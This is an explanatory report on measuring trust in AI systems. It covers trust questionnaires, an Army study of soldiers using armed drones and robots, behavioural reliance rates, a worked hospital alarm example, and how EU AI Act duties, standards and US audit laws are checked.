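That measure, however, was the slope of a curve showing how steeply a person's preference for sorting by hand rose with the penalty. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. So the experiment suggests that TOAST doesn't predict how people respond to higher stakes, but it leaves open whether TOAST predicts how much they rely on a system overall. Earlier that year, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for predicting when operators will misuse or neglect a system, but their own experiment doesn't support that use.

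### 114 soldiers and a "battle buddy"

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), researchers at a US Army laboratory, thought that the existing questionnaires were too general for weapons and had been validated mostly with civilians or inexperienced young personnel. So for *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, they collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a planning exercise around a table to firing live rounds.

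| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots that the Army expects to have by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled and took apart drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed robot |
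| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises, on a network linking many systems |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

The team wrote a new questionnaire with advice from soldiers at West Point, the Army's academy. Respondents say whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier who fights beside them, for jobs that could get somebody killed, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. This is a better question than whether the system "has integrity", because it specifies the task and the alternative. A soldier might trust a drone to watch a flank but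 want a human to decide who is an enemy.

Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded from their first results that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. Their factor analysis of answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the integration event produced four factors. One concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, another negligence and danger, and a third how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. The researchers partly blamed confusing wording, including items that combined two questions.

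The small sample may be another reason. The three events involved 67 soldiers, some of whom filled in the questionnaire several times. Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,500 people because factor analysis needs large samples. With so few soldiers, some of the four factors could be noise. The Army team plans to revise the questionnaire. The researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the force-on-force exercises, recording them with microphones and body cameras as they planned, fought and argued about what had gone wrong. They were still analysing the recordings when they published.

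### Watching what people do

Observers can record reliance case by case, which Raees and Papangelis see as its main advantage over a general impression of trust. The most useful behaviours to record are whether people follow an output, override it, check it, or approve it without looking, though each can be a misleading sign of trust.

| Behaviour | What an observer can record | How it can mislead |
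|---|---|---|
| Following | Share of outputs that the user acts on | Following everything is correct if every output is right |
| Overriding | Share of outputs that the user rejects or reverses | A nurse may agree with an alarm but have a more urgent patient |
| Checking | How often the user opens the underlying data, or looks at the system | Hospital rules may require a check, whatever the nurse thinks |
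| Approving automatically | Approvals faster than anyone could read the output, or planted errors that the user lets through | The user may have checked the work somewhere else |

Automatic approval is a particular concern with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs and may ask the user to approve each step. An approval rate of 99% could come from a careful programmer with an excellent agent or a careless programmer with any agent. Testers can distinguish the two by planting errors. If they slip 20 faulty changes into a week's work and the programmer approves 18, the approvals were a weak safeguard. Testers have to do this where the faulty changes can't cause damage, and a programmer who knows about the test will be more careful than usual.

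People can rely on an alarm in two ways, by acting when it sounds and by taking its silence to mean that all is well. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews research which found that false alarms make people less willing to act, and missed events make them less willing to trust the silence. The hospital's tool stayed silent for 8,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorated. If nurses began to skip their rounds because no alarm had sounded, those 100 patients would be worse off than before the hospital bought the tool. A record of which alarms the nurses acted on would not show that they were skipping rounds.

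What counts as reliance also depends on the role designers give the person. Doing nothing means refusing the AI's advice if the system needs a person's approval to proceed, but relying on it if the system proceeds unless a person objects. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated several such arrangements for getting a vehicle across a minefield. The results changed significantly when they changed only how the human took part and kept technical performance the same. The simulated humans followed simple rules, such as one who grew more "paranoid" after each road that looked clear, so the simulation can't show how real soldiers would behave. It is still a good reason not to apply a reliance figure from one arrangement to another.

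### Two rates of appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, an experimenter needs to know what they would have done without it. Usually, people decide alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simple measure called the switch rate, which is how often people change to the AI's answer when it differs from their first one.

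The switch rate doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so researchers split it into two rates of appropriate reliance:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice}}{\text{all cases where people were wrong at first and the advice was correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where people kept a correct answer against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases where people were right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

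A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideally, a person would score 100% on both.

Suppose two teams of nurses each judge a few hundred old patient records, and each team disagrees with the tool 70 times. For each team, the tool is right in 40 of those cases and the nurses are right in the other 30.

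| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Overall switch rate | 40 of 70 (57%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Change in correct decisions | 16 more | 8 fewer |

Both teams switched 40 times, so they would score the same on a measure of adoption. But the tool improved Team A's decisions and made Team B's worse. People often misjudge when to follow such a tool. Patton cites several experiments in which people with an automated aid were less accurate than the aid alone, because they overruled it when it was right.

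The two rates can only be measured if people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Doing so may make them more stubborn or more careful than usual. It may not be possible on a hospital ward, where nobody writes down a judgement about a patient before an alarm sounds. Hospitals can more easily record how often staff act on correct alarms and how often they act on false ones.

### How closely do stated trust and reliance agree?

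Patton collected the correlations that earlier studies had reported between people's stated trust in automation and their reliance on it, measured by how often they used it or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means that trust scores don't predict reliance at all and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more trusting half of people are also in the more reliant half, compared with 50% by chance. A hospital that surveyed its nurses' trust in an alarm system would therefore learn very little about which nurses follow the alarms.

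The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. The studies date from 1992 to 2022, so they don't cover today's AI assistants. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a published version of the review, also covers experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. When reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A vendor who improves a product and then surveys its users may therefore overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

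Trust may predict checking somewhat better than it predicts use. People who trusted automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31 after Patton excluded a study that didn't track eye movements. But the evidence is weak because the remaining figures came from groups of 35 and 6 people.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a higher correlation of 0.43 between participants' trust in an AI system and their agreement with its advice. Participants were in groups that saw different explanations or none, and the correlation was negative within each of the three groups with a reported figure (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen when some groups both trust the system more and agree with it more on average, but the most trusting people within a group agree with it slightly less. The overall figure therefore reflects differences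 between groups as well as between people, so it can't show that a person who trusts the system more will follow its advice more.

By November, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) was calling the trust scale a measure of "subjective reliance". It presented the same overall correlation from the same data, but the researchers had changed their minds about what the questions measure. Some participants did behave as the theory predicts. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

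The kind of trust may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a decision, talked to a conversational AI and decided again. Of the dimensions of trust measured, only belief in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and participants' opinion before the conversation was a much stronger predictor. If the result holds up, a score that averages competence with other kinds of trust will predict behaviour worse than the competence questions alone.

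The link between trust and use is weak partly because people compare a system with themselves, as well as with an ideal. In Patton's own experiments, in which participants managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, they used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. A nurse with 20 years' experience may think highly of the alarm tool and still prefer her own judgement, while a new nurse may follow it despite his doubts because he doubts himself more. People also generally rely on automation more when they are close to overload. Porter and Fealing add boredom as another factor.

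Most of these correlations also compare people with one another, and people use rating scales differently, so one nurse's 5 may be another's 6. Even if the correlation between people is low, each nurse may still rely on the tool more as her own trust in it grows. Surveys may therefore be more useful for tracking the same staff over time than for predicting who will act on an alarm. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural measures, and the evidence firmly supports this.

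### A campaign for more trust

Suppose the hospital puts the tool on its wards and, as in the trial, gets 400 correct alarms and 1,600 false ones. Staff act on 60% of the correct alarms and 25% of the false ones. They reach 240 of the 500 deteriorating patients, or 48%, and make 400 unnecessary visits.

These nurses are using some judgement. They act on 640 of the 2,000 alarms, or 32%. If they had picked 640 at random, they would have reached only about 128 deteriorating patients.

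The hospital's managers want to raise the 48% figure, so they use posters and talks to tell staff to trust the tool. The staff do, and they now act on 75% of correct alarms and 45% of false ones.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign | Better-judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms acted on | 240 of 400 (60%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| False alarms acted on | 400 of 1,600 (25%) | 720 of 1,600 (45%) | 400 of 1,600 (25%) |
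| All alarms acted on | 32% | 51% | 35% |
| Deteriorating patients reached through the tool | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Responses that were needed | 38% | 29% | 43% |

The campaign succeeds if judged by adoption, since staff now act on half of all alarms instead of a third. It also helps 60 more patients, but it adds 320 unnecessary visits, more than five for each extra patient helped.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates people's ability to tell real signals from false ones from their willingness to act. The usual measure of ability is

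$$d' = z(\text{share of correct alarms acted on}) - z(\text{share of false alarms acted on})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A nurse who couldn't tell the alarms apart at all would have a $d'$ of 0. The campaign takes the staff from 0.93 to 0.80. A drop that small could be chance, but there is no sign that they got any better at recognising correct alarms. They simply became readier to act on all of them.

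The campaign may still have been worthwhile. If each unnecessary visit takes ten minutes, the extra ones use about 53 hours of nursing time, and many hospitals would gladly accept that to reach 60 deteriorating patients sooner. The harm would be greater if the visits pulled nurses away from other sick patients, or if staff learned to ignore the tool after months of false alarms. Managers need to weigh these effects separately, because a rise in the trust score doesn't measure them.

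The last column shows what better-judged trust would look like. Staff reach the same 300 patients but make no more unnecessary visits than before, and $d'$ rises to 1.35. Posters are unlikely to achieve this, because nurses would need some way to recognise the alarms that are probably false, such as training on past cases or a display of the readings that set off the alarm. Even if staff used the alarms perfectly, they would reach only 80% of the patients who deteriorated, because the tool never raised an alarm for the other 100.

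### Plummer's four questions

Plummer would make adoption by soldiers the decisive standard, and he also wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production. He proposes four questions for judging a system from the operator's side: does it work on a poor network, does it reduce mental load, can people connect it to other command post systems "without an engineering degree", and does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? He gives no test methods or pass marks, but testers could supply both.

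Testers can measure the effects of poor connectivity by slowing the network, delaying messages or cutting the link for a few minutes, in random order, while operators repeat the same task. They would record how much worse the results get under each condition, and should also check whether operators notice the problem. A map that freezes for ten minutes and still looks current is more dangerous than one that goes blank, because a soldier may act on it.

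**Mental load.** Operators can do a realistic job with and without the AI and then fill in a workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, in which they rate, for example, how much effort the task took. Patton points out that performance on the main task reveals a heavy load only once people are overloaded, because until then they can compensate by trying harder. A simple second task, such as answering radio calls, helps show how much attention they have left. Usage figures can be misleading here because people depend more on automation when they are overworked, so a confusing system that adds to the workload might also get a lot of use.

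The natural way to test ease of integration is to give an ordinary unit the equipment and its manual, with no vendor staff on site. Testers would time how long the unit takes to get the system exchanging data with its existing equipment, and count the calls for help. At the Army's integration event, engineers connected the sensors, weapons and vehicles, and soldiers used the result. The event could therefore show whether soldiers trusted an integrated system, but not whether they could have integrated it themselves.

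Testers can cause faults on purpose, such as a dead sensor, a wrong classification or a complete shutdown, without telling operators when to expect them. They can then measure how long operators take to notice, whether operators can finish the job by other means, and what harm occurs in the meantime. Testers should keep observing operators after the fault, because some people will stop using a system after one failure and others will keep using it as before.

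At the Army's live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups, whose drones performed with different levels of success, and asked about their trust before and after. There were also unplanned failures. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned before it could fire at its targets, so only four of its six soldiers could adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on soldiers' trust.

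Plummer's questions are mainly about trustworthiness rather than trust. A system that passes all four could still go unused because soldiers had heard bad things about the previous model, and soldiers could also be fond of a system that fails all four.

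## What do compliance staff accept as evidence that a system can be trusted?

The hospital's compliance staff check other people's records against the rules for the tool, rather than rerunning the trial or observing nurses themselves. Many rules are too vague for this. For example, *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, calls for high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Two honest people could disagree about whether the hospital's 80% is appropriate.

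The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The alarm tool would probably count as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The hospital would be a deployer, with fewer duties.

### From a duty to a record

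Compliance staff can check a duty only if it has a control (a step that fulfils the duty), a record that the step took place, a responsible person and a date. For accuracy, the control might be a test of every release against a threshold the vendor chose beforehand. The test report is the record, the test lead who signs it is the responsible person, and the date shows that the test came before the sale.

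*What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, rejects undated evidence and recommends putting the same header on every such record. The header gives the system and version, the test date, who ran the test, the method, the findings, what the company decided to do about them, who accepted the remaining risk, and when the next review is due.

| Duty in the AI Act | Control | Record | Responsible person | Date |
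|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Review hazards and decide which remaining risks are acceptable | Risk register with signatures | Vendor's head of safety | Every release, and after any serious incident |
| Logging (Article 12) | The tool records each alarm, its time and the software version | Event log | Vendor's lead engineer | Continuous, with storage for at least six months |
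| Human oversight (Article 14) | Nurses can dismiss an alarm, and a manager can switch the tool off | Design description and training records | Ward manager | Before first use, then yearly |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Test against thresholds chosen in advance | Test report, and figures in the instructions for use | Vendor's test lead | Before every release |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the quality system and technical file against the Act | Signed declaration, and a certificate if an outside body took part | Vendor's chief executive | Before sale, and after any substantial modification |

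The duties and the six-month minimum come from the Act. The rest is one way a vendor and a hospital might fill in the table.

Risk management is the broadest duty. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify the risks of a system's intended use, evaluate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse, add what they learn once the system is on the market, and take measures against the risks they find. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges or by what standard. It is more exact about testing, which must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers therefore have to set the pass mark before they see the results, but they can choose the number. Compliance staff can check that the hospital set its 75% threshold before it measured 80%, but they can't look up whether 75% is high enough.

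The article also covers only risks that design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce. The vendor has to consider how much training the nurses are likely to have had, but it can't do much about a ward with too few nurses to answer the alarms.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risky situations and monitor how the system works in use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of a related article, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, gives a six-month minimum for keeping these logs. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified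 the result. The maker of an alarm tool must decide for itself which events are relevant, so logging may be harder to check than it looks.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. Such a log can satisfy the usual reading of Article 12, but in a hospital it would show an alarm at 3:12 a.m. and not that two nurses each thought the other had gone to the bedside.

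*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024; full text in AGORA) requires providers to design systems for human oversight, so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. In a hospital, compliance staff can verify that a stop button exists and that the ward manager has been trained, but it is much harder to establish from a file whether a tired nurse would overrule the tool.

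The accuracy duty changes more than the others when it is turned into a checklist. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which at least gives buyers a figure to hold them to. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into yes-or-no items, one of which is whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits". Anyone can check that, but the item omits the original question of whether the system is accurate enough. A tool that caught one deteriorating patient in ten would also get a yes if its maker had written the figure down.

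### Who does the assessing

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that it meets the requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the wording before the 2026 amendments, lets providers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, do this assessment themselves. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and verifies its design process.

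Makers of medical devices follow the existing procedure for devices, with the AI requirements added. This often involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Some biometric systems also need a notified body. For these systems, the body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

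The law requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, because test results apply only to the version tested. But it makes a generous exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider that predicted the changes well, or described them broadly, can therefore keep its original assessment while the system's behaviour changes.

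### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU leaves many of the details to technical standards. A provider doesn't have to follow them, but a harmonised standard has a legal effect that ordinary standards lack. It gets this effect in four steps:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard.
2. Their committees draft it, collect comments from national members and publish it.
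3. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a system or provider that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The last step is the presumption of conformity, which means a provider does not have to argue that its way of managing risk or keeping logs is good enough. An authority that disagrees has to explain why. The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, so a provider might have it for quality management but not for accuracy.

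The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, before most of the standards existed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and the law firm Cooley gives the missing standards as the main reason for the longest delay. Companies knew their duties, because the Act's text was already final, but they didn't know what evidence an authority would accept.

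| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, such as hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EN 18286, quality management | Has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft, with members for comment since May 2026 |
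| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |

Cooley gives the dates for the duties, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, gives the October date for EN 18286. The drafts are CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and two entries in iTeh Standards' online catalogue, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. After these drafts become standards, the Commission must still review and cite them before they give any presumption of conformity.

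EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI and, as of December 2026, the only one. It covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to CMS, a law firm that analysed the draft, it turns Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. The alarm tool's vendor could follow the standard fully and still gain no presumption that the tool is accurate, robust or able to keep a log. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything".

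The presumption also gives the people who write standards much influence over what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. Her inquiry also covered whether the process is inclusive enough. For example, a patients' group that objected to a definition of acceptable risk would need to know which committee was writing it.

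No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, and the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice instead. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Four kinds of criterion

Rules elsewhere lead compliance staff to check the same sorts of things. Most checks establish whether a document exists, somebody met a deadline, somebody reported a number, or an outsider attested to something.

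California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Checking that a framework is online takes minutes, but finding out whether the company follows it takes far longer. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer some reason to follow it but also a reason to promise little.

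The same two laws require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know only when the company learned of the incident and when it reported it, although the company may dispute the first time. Meeting every deadline doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, because a developer can have many incidents and report them all on time, and no deadline starts for incidents it never notices.

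New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a number. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the formula is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

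If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women to the next round, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with this part of the law. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chose good candidates.

Few employers seem to publish the ratio. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

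The city's own checks also found little. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, so even a precise criterion can produce different results depending on how thoroughly reviewers check.

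Outsiders can also attest that an organisation or a system meets a standard. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside certifier checks, for instance, that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and audited itself. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. It covers the company's management system and isn't a test result for any model the company has released since. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal.

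Two newer arrangements in the United States also rely on outside auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what will be audited.

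| Kind of criterion | Example | What compliance staff can check | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | Safety frameworks in California and New York | Whether the framework is online and covers the required topics | The organisation |
| Somebody meets a deadline | Incident reports within 72 hours or 15 days | When the company learned of the incident and when it reported it | The organisation |
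| Somebody reports a number | Impact ratios in New York City | Whether an auditor calculated the ratios within the past year | The system, without a pass mark |
| An outsider attests | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Whether the certificate is valid and what it covers | The organisation |

Most of these criteria test the organisation, although an outsider could just as well attest to a system, as notified bodies do for some medical devices, and the AI Act's technical file must contain test results. Testing the organisation is sensible because a company may release several models a year, and each release makes the old test results less relevant, while a good procedure for reporting incidents applies to the next model too. But these criteria have the same weakness as Pomales and Charnetzki's checklist, so a buyer who wants to know about the alarm tool still has to ask for its error rates.

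### The hospital's file

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and its compliance staff have decided to apply the AI Act's high-risk duties now, although the law won't require this for medical devices until August 2028. They ask for the trial results broken down by skin colour, because the tool uses readings from oxygen sensors, some of which are less accurate on darker skin.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
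|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated | 400 | 100 |
| Patients the tool flagged | 328 (82%) | 72 (72%) |
| 95% range for that share | 78 to 86% | 63 to 81% |
| Patients the tool missed | 72 (18%) | 28 (28%) |

The AI Act has no numerical rule for comparing these groups, so the staff use one from American employment practice as an illustration. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. Here the ratio is 72% divided by 82%, or 0.88, so the tool passes.

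The tool does less well against the testers' pass mark of 75%, catching 72% of deteriorating patients with darker skin. With only 100 patients, the true figure could well be above 75%, but the trial hasn't shown this.

The two results differ because the four-fifths rule compares the groups only with each other. A very poor tool that flagged 40% of one group and 35% of the other would have almost the same ratio, 0.875. The ratio also depends on what the staff count. If they count missed patients, the tool misses those with darker skin 1.56 times as often, which seems much worse than a ratio of 0.88. The ratio also has a margin of error, from about 0.77 to 1.00, which extends below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the staff can't be sure that the tool passes.

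The rest of the file is in good order. It contains a signed risk register, a dated test report, a training plan for the ward and instructions for use that give a recall of 80%. Under the Act, the instructions should also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", but the vendor decided that this wasn't appropriate. The compliance staff withhold approval because the tool doesn't keep an event log.

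Twenty-eight patients with darker skin deteriorated without an alarm. The hospital would use the log to find out whether the gap between the groups continues after the trial, or whether an update has made it worse. If a patient died, the log would also help investigators establish whether the tool had raised an alarm.

The vendor can probably add a log within weeks. That would complete the file, but the tool would still catch only 72% of deteriorating patients with darker skin. For that figure to affect approval, the compliance staff would have to add a requirement for each group to the hospital's own approval policy, because neither the Act nor the four-fifths rule includes one.

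### Trustworthiness as conformity

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, criticise the EU for treating trustworthiness as the acceptability of risk. The Act sorts systems by risk and places duties on the riskier ones. A system that fulfils these duties counts as acceptable and therefore as trustworthy. After reviewing studies of trust in public-sector AI, they concluded that this view is too simple. They doubt that the law can produce public trust on demand and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

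The hospital's file shows why acceptability is a weak basis for trust. By signing the risk register, the vendor's head of safety accepted that the tool would miss some patients. The patients who bear that risk didn't take part in the decision, and those with darker skin are more likely to be missed.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* goes further. It treats trust as a relationship and denies that a system can acquire trustworthiness by meeting standards. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that complies with every rule. The paper also warns of "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts principles and checklists to look ethical without changing what it does. Among other remedies, it recommends involving communities throughout development and documenting who took part and how their values shaped the result. That would probably improve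 many systems, but it would also add another compliance document, and an organisation could fake a consultation as easily as any other evidence.

Both criticisms are convincing about the word "trustworthy". A complete file contributes to assurance, but it doesn't show that patients or nurses trust the tool or that they should. This is mainly an argument against the label, and the duties themselves may still be useful.

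The main argument for recording duties is that it makes somebody answerable. If a patient dies after the tool fails to raise an alarm, the file identifies who accepted the risk, when they did so and which test results they had. *Article 17* of the AI Act requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The people who hold these responsibilities must also get adequate money, staff, information and computing power. These resources matter because a risk owner without a budget mostly serves as somebody to blame, and Plummer suspects that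 assigning blame is the purpose of compliance.

Authorities can also enforce a recorded duty without first proving that a system hurt anyone. A company that can't produce a required log when an inspector asks for it is already in breach. No authority could fine a company for making a product that nurses don't trust. The compliance site myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the maximum penalty for breaching the accuracy duty as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

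This defence depends on authorities checking, and New York City's experience isn't encouraging. Local Law 144 sets a precise formula and requires an independent audit and published results, but city officials overlooked most of the potential breaches that state auditors found. The AI Act has much larger fines and more detailed duties, but its high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well authorities will enforce them.

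## Do the three measures agree about the same system?

Testers, users and compliance staff rarely judge the same system at the same time, and apparently no study has asked all three to do so and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from interviews and surveys of similar groups, and from a few systems with records long enough to show what each measure missed.

### What interviews and surveys find

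For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven "decision subjects", people who had been subject to an AI-assisted decision, mostly when applying for a job. Both groups defined trust much as Lee and See do.

The practitioners and decision subjects differed over what would earn that trust. Three practitioners thought it important to be open about how their team worked, such as how it had prepared the data, but no decision subjects mentioned this. Both groups wanted more interactive systems. The practitioners wanted people to be able to explore a recommendation, while the decision subjects wanted to argue with it.

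The practitioners also disagreed among themselves. One took continued use and a lack of complaints as a sign that trust was intact, while three others warned that behaviour can be misleading. Certificates impressed many people in both groups, but five of the seven decision subjects said it mattered who had issued them. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed 14 people, so these counts are only illustrations. They didn't interview users or regulators, and four of the decision subjects were engineers or software developers, who may think more like practitioners than most job applicants do.

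*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that includes people from all three groups. The "supply chain" is the series of organisations that produce a language model, adapt it, build it into a product and use it. The researchers interviewed 71 people at 12 organisations, including 20 engineers and AI researchers, 15 legal, risk and governance staff, and a few end-users. Some engineers talked mainly about how quickly a system answered, and some product managers about whether it might offend somebody. Governance staff asked whether the people who labelled the training data had been treated properly and whether the data contained copyrighted material. These criteria don't contradict each other, since a system can answer quickly and be lawfully trained but still offend people.

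The checks often come one after another. One engineer had to convince a product manager of a system's quality before a governance board vetted it. This works only if each group knows what the others have checked. A product manager admitted to "some inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line", and added that sometimes nobody down the line deals with it.

People don't necessarily believe in their own group's measure either. An AI governance officer wanted their employer to do more than "just meeting the legal bar", but accepted that it had to release products quickly to keep its customers. Thirteen employees of companies that supplied language models distrusted their employer but kept working there. Balayn and colleagues weren't trying to measure how common such views are. They also recruited extra user-experience researchers after noticing that these researchers often clashed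 with engineers, so their sample probably contains more disagreement than a random one would.

Surveys show more clearly how large the differences are. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, an early survey, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked a census-matched sample of 743 Americans, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners about 12 values. They left trust off the list because it was too general and overlapped with other values. After they removed inattentive participants, 516, 607 and 140 remained. About three-quarters of the public put safety among their top five values. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often.

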